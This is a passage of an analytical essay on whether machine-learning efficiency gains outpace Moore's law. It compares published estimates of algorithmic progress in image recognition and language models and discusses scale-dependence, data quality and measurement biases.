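The strongest opposing argument comes from Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that use growing computation win by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

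Sutton's explanation is Moore's law, or more generally the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems because it helps within the span of a typical project. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the rest. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation increases.

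If this is right, learning can't replace progress in chips, because learning is how AI researchers put that progress to use. Sutton writes that if computation stayed constant, human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". The flexibility that Karpathy praised then looks less encouraging, because a program that gets better with more compute may also stop getting better without more.

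But Sutton's examples all come from decades in which computation was becoming cheaper. They show which methods win under those conditions, but they are little evidence of what researchers would discover if they had to work with the same machines for twenty years. Sutton also writes that the extra computation helped once "a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means is also progress in learning.

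In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week later, Brooks objects that people had moved their ingenuity into designing networks and preparing data. Image-recognition networks can spot an object anywhere in a picture because people designed their first layers to do so. Learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. If Brooks is right, better design can save computation without any improvement in chips. Brooks also thought that relying on ever more computation was unsustainable, because some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. So far that warning looks premature, because developers have kept training larger models, partly by spending more.

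Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that text generated by other models can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in it still have to come from people. Learning may therefore depend on a growing supply of data as well as more computing power.

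### Three separate claims

People who say that machine learning could take over from Moore's law may mean that it improves faster than chips, that it would keep improving if chips stopped, or that it can improve computing in general. Any of these could be true without the others. Hernandez and Brown's measurements are mainly evidence about whether learning improves faster than chips, while DeBenedictis's proposal requires learning to keep improving without better chips and to be useful well beyond AI.

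The claim that learning improves faster than chips is the easiest of these to check. It would gain support if the compute needed for a fixed result fell faster than the price of computation over the same years, across many tasks chosen in advance. It would lose support if the fast rates appeared only on a few popular benchmarks, or only when researchers measured chip progress by the number of components instead of price.

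It is much harder to establish whether learning would keep improving if chips stopped improving, because methods and computers have improved together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that measures how much newer methods improve a model's capabilities at a fixed amount of training compute, and repeats this for small and large amounts. Similar gains at every amount would suggest that learning can improve without larger computers, while gains that appear only in large training runs would support Sutton's view.

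Even that result wouldn't be conclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. But it also points out that researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because their computers were growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they might get better at small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. A few years of good progress after chips stalled wouldn't prove the opposite either, since developers could keep buying more of the same chips for a while.

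For learning to improve computing in general, ordinary programs such as databases and physical simulations would have to become cheaper or more useful, even after counting the cost of training. The best evidence would be gains across a broad sample of programs that weren't chosen for being easy to improve. If the gains were limited to tasks that have plenty of examples and can tolerate small errors, learning would be valuable but have a narrower reach than the transistor. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) suggests that machine learning could also contribute indirectly, by helping engineers design circuits. That could benefit every program that runs on the resulting chips, but it would extend progress in hardware instead of replacing it.

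## How fast has machine learning become more efficient?

By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between two and ten each year. Even a factor of two is faster than Moore's law, which corresponds to a factor of 1.41 a year. But the data behind these estimates are limited, the margins of error are wide, and researchers disagree about what has improved.

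### Better methods as extra compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). The gain can therefore differ between small and large training runs.

The simple scaling law, L = E + k·C^(−a), makes a worked example possible. Suppose a new method lowers the constant k to k′ and leaves E and a alone. Setting the old and new losses equal and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

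f = (k/k′)^(1/a)

C doesn't appear in the answer, so this gain is the same for every training run. In the earlier example a was 0.1, so lowering k by a tenth brought a gain of (1/0.9)^10, or 2.9. With a = 0.05, the same improvement would bring a gain of (1/0.9)^20, or 8.2. The gain is larger because extra compute helps less, so the old method needs more of it to match the new one. An error in estimating a can therefore become a much larger error in the gain.

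A new method can change the value of a itself. If k is 1 and a rises from 0.1 to 0.11, f(C) is C^(1/11), which is 1.9 for a run of a thousand units of compute and 3.5 for a run of a million. Because the improvement depends on the scale of the run, no single number describes it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who buys ten times as much compute and also adopts a method that is 2.9 times as efficient has 29 times as much effective compute. Hernandez and Brown applied this measure to the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold and efficiency about 25-fold, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. They consider this figure more speculative than their other results because it describes what would have happened if someone had scaled up 2012 methods that far.

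### Image recognition since 2012

Hernandez and Brown used the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field, as their fixed level. AlexNet labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The version they trained included the right label in its first five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each one needed to match that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of FLOPs per image by the number of images and the number of passes over the whole collection.

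By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had seven years earlier. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.7 each year. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes over the data or by doing less arithmetic in each pass:

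| Network | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from cheaper passes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet (second version) | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet | 22x | 2x | 44x |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the training data, but it needed so few passes that it used less compute in total. EfficientNet needed four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. Fewer passes accounted for 4.5 of its roughly 5.5 doublings in efficiency, and less compute per pass accounted for the other one. ShuffleNet gained slightly more from less compute per pass than from fewer passes.

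The measured gain depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. For the newer networks, a small change in how quickly training reduced the size of its adjustments to the parameters often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, while hardly affecting final accuracy.

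Other choices make the figure too low. Only AlexNet was optimised for AlexNet's level of accuracy, since the designers of the other networks aimed higher. The rerun of AlexNet also probably started from better initial parameter values than the original.

Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the gain to ideas that aren't specific to photographs, such as connections that skip layers and better ways of choosing a network's size. This makes it more plausible that other tasks improved too. At a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet, the compute required fell tenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months. For English-to-French translation, it fell 61-fold in three years. They also found an eightfold gain in a year at Go and a fivefold gain in two months at the video game Dota 2, but in both cases a team was improving its own recent program.

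Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. They collected 124 networks tested on ImageNet and fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, the number of training images and the year. The formula allows for both compute and data becoming more useful as methods improve. They estimated that better methods alone doubled effective compute every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 3.6 to 25.4 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between about 1.4 and 10.

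Part of the difference from the earlier 16 months may come from the choice of accuracy level. To illustrate this problem, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to get 60% of first guesses right halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% in less than a month. Old networks could barely reach the highest levels with any amount of compute, so almost any later method looks like an enormous improvement there. But Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same pace at their two accuracy levels, so the choice may matter mainly near the limit of what current networks can do.

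### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to text. The researchers gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had all the data they needed: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the publication date, and the loss on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank.

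They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. To include progress in methods, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with time:

N_eff = N·e^(g·t) and D_eff = D·e^(h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If two models have the same number of parameters and the same amount of training data, the one published later counts as larger, and g and h set how quickly this advantage grows. Training compute is about 6·N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

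The researchers tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold increase per year (1.8 to 6.3). Progress seemed faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years showed little difference, so they found no strong evidence of a lasting speed-up.

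Later work widened the range but did not change the central estimate. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the result as 3x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data. It also mentions an error in the original code that had little effect on the numbers.

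The best-known figure from the original study is a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x, calculated by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.83 a year and reaches 22,000x in 9.6 years, which roughly fits those dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* dates the same gain to 2012–2023, but 11 years at that pace would give about 93,000x.

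The 22,000x figure is also an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x, partly because early researchers never trained their models with very large amounts of compute. The researchers caution that some older methods outperform newer ones at small scales. They also say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger old one.

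They also estimated that one invention, the Transformer, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x (interval 3.3x to 45.7x), equal to nearly two years of average progress. The 61-fold gain in translation that Hernandez and Brown reported also came from a switch to the Transformer. The gain from a single invention can vary widely with the task, the method it replaced and, as experiments with LSTMs suggest, the amount of compute.

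### How far could these estimates be wrong?

Newer language models usually have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another problem, which occurs even among models from the same year. The formula for estimating progress assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In reality some are ahead, and a developer may decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work.

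Suppose a company with excellent methods trains a model on a modest amount of data, and a rival with worse methods uses ten times as much data to reach the same loss. A researcher who can't observe the quality of the methods will conclude that extra data hardly helps. As datasets grow and losses fall over the years, the researcher will attribute too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time, and so overestimate algorithmic progress.

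The standard estimate can also be too low, if developers with better methods use more data. Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger. In a simulation where true progress was 45% a year, the standard estimate was 93% when developers with better methods used less data and 16.5% when they used more. These estimates depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers' methods differ.

One piece of evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that β, the exponent that describes how much data helps, is about 0.04, but in experiments that keep the training method fixed it is about 0.37. The yearly rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high.

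This correction would be drastic because it applies to the rate of exponential growth, not the total. The compute requirement would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and the 22,000x would shrink to about 3x. Whitfill calls the calculation a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers thought the difference came from the size of the models in their data.

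Such slow progress is hard to reconcile with more direct comparisons. Hernandez and Brown retrained their networks and measured the compute, so they didn't need to estimate β. Epoch AI compares two of OpenAI's language models, gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. That implies efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 2 to 5 a year, although better data may account for some of this. Whitfill's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but a weaker reason to think progress was close to zero.

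Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, to estimate the separate effects of compute, release date and developer. To match the results of some developers, small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date. Progress across the whole field raised efficiency by an average factor of only 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period.

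### From loss to capability

Benchmarks measure more of a modern model's abilities than loss does, but models often reach the top score within a year or two, so a single benchmark can't show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, chosen so that the gap between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

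The study then fits the line

capability = k·ln(C) + b

C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k separately using three generations of Llama, Meta's series of open models. Each generation includes models of several sizes trained in the same way, so differences within a generation should come from compute. This avoids much of the bias that Whitfill describes.

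On average, k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute required for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which generation of models is used to estimate k. Using the first Llama models gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of those with the highest capability, gives a central estimate of 9x.

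Other researchers track the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability, and fit a trend line to these record-setting models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method and estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. "Catch-up" refers to matching a capability that some model already has.

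These trend lines often rest on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, another company's model, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Epoch AI dismisses such cases as outliers but says that they undermine trust in the approach. Its best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. This estimate includes gains from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text.

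A rate of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. The explanation may be better data, or methods whose gains grow with the size of the training run, in which case the measured rate could be right without a million-fold improvement in the algorithms themselves.

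### The cost of running a model

The compute needed to run a trained model has also fallen. Hernandez and Brown found that image-recognition networks became 18 times as efficient to run in five years at AlexNet's accuracy, and 10 times as efficient in three and a half years at a higher accuracy. These rates are close to those for training, though they come from only two comparisons.

For language models, most of the evidence comes from prices. According to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or when companies accept lower profits to compete. To remove these effects, the paper looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about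 3 a year from better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined one estimate based on running costs with three based on training and arrived at an efficiency gain of 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. The running-cost estimate came from related work by Gundlach, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It is also based on a few open models over a short period.

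### Why the estimates differ

| Task and source | Period | Yearly factor | What was held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | AlexNet's accuracy |
| Translation (Hernandez and Brown) | 2014–2017 | 4x | Translation quality |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2012–2022 | 2.5x (1.4–10x) | Accuracy, through a fitted formula |
| Predicting text (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) | Loss, through a fitted formula |
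| Academic questions (Mertens and colleagues) | 2022–2025 | about 3.5x | MMLU-Pro score; average across the field |
| Many benchmarks (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | up to 2025 | 6x (1–50x) | Combined capability score |
| Many benchmarks (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 2023–2025 | 16–60x | Capability level; record-setting models only |
| All training of language models (Epoch AI) | best guess in 2026 | 10x (2–50x) | Capability |
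| Running language models, price (Gundlach and colleagues) | up to 2025 | 5–10x | Benchmark score |
| Running language models, algorithms only (Gundlach and colleagues) | up to 2025 | about 3x | Benchmark score |
| Mostly training, some running (Tadepalli) | pooled in 2026 | 2.5x (1.5–7.5x) | Performance on a fixed task |

Some of these studies measure the average model and others the best one, and the results can differ widely even within the same data. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, average efficiency rose 7.5-fold, while the smallest amount of compute that any major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell 8,000-fold. With hundreds of models to choose from, the record is likely to belong to one that is unusually efficient or happens to suit the test.

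Studies that fit a formula have a different weakness. They measure how much performance improves each year at a fixed amount of compute or data, then convert that gain into compute by dividing it by how much extra compute or data improves performance. This divisor is small and hard to estimate, so small errors in it can change the result a lot, which is why Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 lead to such different answers and why Whitfill's β could matter so much.

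The estimates also differ in which improvements they count. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. None of the training estimates fully separates algorithms from data, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of the gain comes from better data. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. In one early case described by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If a study counts only the small model's compute, it records a large gain in efficiency but omits the compute used to train the larger model.

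Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists three well-known figures, which imply that the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is for training between 2012 and 2023, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is for running open models.

For language models, efficiency has probably improved faster than chips did. In Nordhaus's data, the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.9 a year between 1980 and 2006. The central estimates for language models are all higher than that, but the lower ends of several ranges are not. For image recognition, the answer depends on the study. One estimate, 1.7x a year, is faster than a doubling every two years but slower than the fall in price. This record covers little more than a decade and a few heavily funded tasks. Almost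 all of the data predate 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall faster.

### Old tasks and new abilities

None of these figures includes the work that first made an ability possible. Hernandez and Brown think this work accounts for more algorithmic progress than the savings they measured, and that 44x may greatly understate the improvement in image recognition. AlexNet performed better than any earlier system. Scaling up those systems to match it would have taken far more compute, but nobody tried, so the gain doesn't appear in any data.

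Hernandez and Brown give Go as another example. DQN was a program from 2013 that learned to play simple video games. A scaled-up version might have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go equally well. The gain over trying every possible move would be astronomical. The gain would be infinite if an old method's loss levelled off at 1.6 bits and a new method reached 1.5, because no amount of extra compute would let the old method catch up. For such cases they recommend comparing the whole curves of performance against compute instead of reducing them to one number.

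The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. Citing a 2024 study, it puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of roughly 2 to 6, and it adds that better algorithms can also make entirely new capabilities possible.

New abilities have also tended to be expensive at first. While the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

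## Do efficiency gains in learning depend on data and ever larger computers?

The compute used to train notable AI models grew about fourfold a year while training methods improved. If better methods save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones, part of the apparent progress in methods came from bigger computers. Better training data raises a similar problem, because good text may run out.

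*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which MIT researchers published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is the most detailed attempt to separate the effects of methods from those of scale. The researchers trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed.

### Taking a modern model apart

Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. They swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

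| Newer component | Its job | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each parameter's adjustments | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Replaces the simple cut-off in each unit | 1.17x |
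| Newer learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05x |

The gains were even smaller in combination. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with the old normalisation, position encoding, cut-off and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33, or 2.7 with a different way of reading the training curves. When they included the earlier switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

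The researchers explain this by comparing a model to a car. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Measuring a part's contribution by replacing it in a well-matched system therefore exaggerates that contribution. The same problem can affect attempts to add up progress from published papers, which usually report the gain from one change at a time.

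Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other work. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which part of the network consists of many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. This lets the model have many parameters without using them all for every token. The researchers put the gain from this design at about 2x, from better data at up to 3x, and from better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.6x. Multiplying these gains by the measured 7.9x gives 76x. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated 22,000x, which is 290 times as large.

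### Why Transformers gain more from scale

The researchers looked for the missing factor in larger training runs, starting with the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a fixed-size set of numbers from one token to the next as its memory. At each token, learned switches called gates control how much of the memory to erase, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. To use a name that appeared 500 tokens ago, the model has to preserve it through 500 updates. Training is also hard to speed up with parallel hardware because each step needs the result of the one before.

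A Transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from those tokens according to their scores. This lets it directly use a name from 500 tokens ago, and during training a computer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. But the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the passage's length.

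The MIT researchers trained modern Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes on the same kind of web text and fitted the simple scaling law to each design. The exponent a, which sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor would take about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

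The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM therefore grows with scale. It was 7.9x at the loss used in the ablations and 29x at a lower loss, and the researchers extrapolate it to about 77x at 2017 compute levels. On the fitted curves, the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute.

Most other changes showed no such effect. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. AdamW and plain gradient descent also had similar exponents to each other. These improvements lower the whole curve without making it noticeably steeper.

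### Model size or data?

The second scale-dependent change did not require a new kind of network. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each would increase about 3.2-fold. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because Kaplan's team based it on small models and did not count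 all of their parameters.

The difference is large for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the budget that the MIT researchers use for 2023. By their formulas, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla split provides a gain equivalent to a factor of 3.7 in compute. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the disadvantage of Kaplan's rule grows in larger runs.

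The more efficient model in this example also needs nearly nine times as much text as the one it replaces, so a developer with only 43 billion tokens could not have gotten the full benefit.

### Adding up the gains

With these curves, the researchers could estimate the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 for a training run of the size typical in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
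| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352x | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 1.9 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360x | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x for the 22,000x estimate. The remaining 6.5x gap could come from better data, errors in the exponents or many small untested improvements.

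In a run of 10^16 FLOPs, the same methods would give a total gain of only about 20x. Moore's law gives 32x in ten years, so for very small models, chips may have improved more than algorithms. This comparison leaves out better data and tokenisation because the estimates for them are so uncertain. If their gains were anywhere near the figures above, algorithms would have improved more than chips even for these models.

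The benefits of chip progress were also spread more evenly, because cheaper transistors helped students and large companies alike. A method that works best in enormous training runs mostly helps the few developers who can afford such runs.

### Measuring the same models against different baselines

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but no new ideas. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Their advantage over a dense Transformer would stay at 2x, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

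Both measurements are correct. The extra compute needed to match the newest model with an LSTM would grow each year. But the company made no discoveries after the first year, and its models improved only because the training runs grew. The second comparison is more useful for predicting what would happen if computers stopped growing, because it shows what new methods added to the best existing ones.

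The estimate of zero yearly progress against dense Transformers depends on the mixture-of-experts gain staying at 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOPs and the other 20x at only 10^20, so the size of the gain is still very uncertain. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests that some studies understate the gain because they don't use the best balance of model size and data for each design. If the gain does grow with scale, comparing against dense Transformers would show some yearly progress, and the case for scale dependence would be stronger than the MIT study suggests.

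### A long extrapolation

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOPs to train. The 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger, so a small error in a scaling exponent has a large effect on the estimated gain. To test this, the researchers widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value. The estimated total gain, originally 3,360x, ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much safer than the total.

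The curves fit the measurements closely, so a large error would more likely come from how the models were trained than from the fit. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers well, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow their gap with Transformers. Similarly, plain gradient descent long seemed far worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

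The figure for rebalancing is based on a guess that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they switched to Chinchilla's. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers split their compute.

The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to AI progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward it, and small models often fail at every attempt. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with the size of the training run.

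*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its yearly estimates that better methods help equally at every scale, though it acknowledges that larger runs might benefit more. Testing this directly would mean comparing old and new methods at several sizes, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Better models or better data?

The MIT experiments did not compare training datasets, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. Then they trained combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOPs each. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by their loss on one fixed text.

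At 10^19 FLOPs, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better models a 3.7x gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44x in six years. Moore's law would give 8x over the same period, which is less than the gain from data but more than the gain from models.

The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Filters chosen for their effect on benchmark scores may especially help on benchmarks like these, so the 12.0x figure could be too high for other uses.

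These results make the usual term "algorithmic progress" misleading, since most studies include the benefits of better text in it. Epoch AI also suggests the term may be a misnomer, since most of the progress might come from data quality. Some of the improvement in data is still algorithmic in the ordinary sense, because filtering web pages takes a program. But people had to write the pages, and a filter can't add facts that none of them contain.

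The distinction affects how long the gains could last. A better training method works on any future dataset, but cleaning up a fixed collection of text can improve it only to a limited extent. Patel and Han warn that progress in this first stage of training could stall if text written by AI models is a poor substitute for new human writing. They did not test this, and they say they have no particular reason to expect it.

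The balance between data and models may also differ in large runs. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity for junk text. A large model can tolerate more junk, and strict filtering leaves it with so little text that it has to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, messier collection. One paper that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows.

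The 3.7x figure probably understates what better models contributed. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design went into making large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. An experiment with small models can't detect that benefit. Their comparison also starts in 2019, after the switch to Transformers.

### Did growing computers shape the methods?

One reply to the MIT study accepts its finding but questions what it implies for a world with fixed compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two formulas. In the usual one,

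capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The extreme scale-dependent version is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both formulas. Raising A again to 1,000 increases it to 100,000 in the first formula and has no effect in the second, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

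The past record might fit the second formula only because researchers expected their computers to keep growing and looked for methods that suited larger machines. If compute stopped growing, they would presumably look for methods that get more from a small training run. Economists call this directed technical change.

Some evidence suggests that such a change could work. The same paper reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That target is fixed and fairly modest, and faster chips may explain part of the reduction in time.

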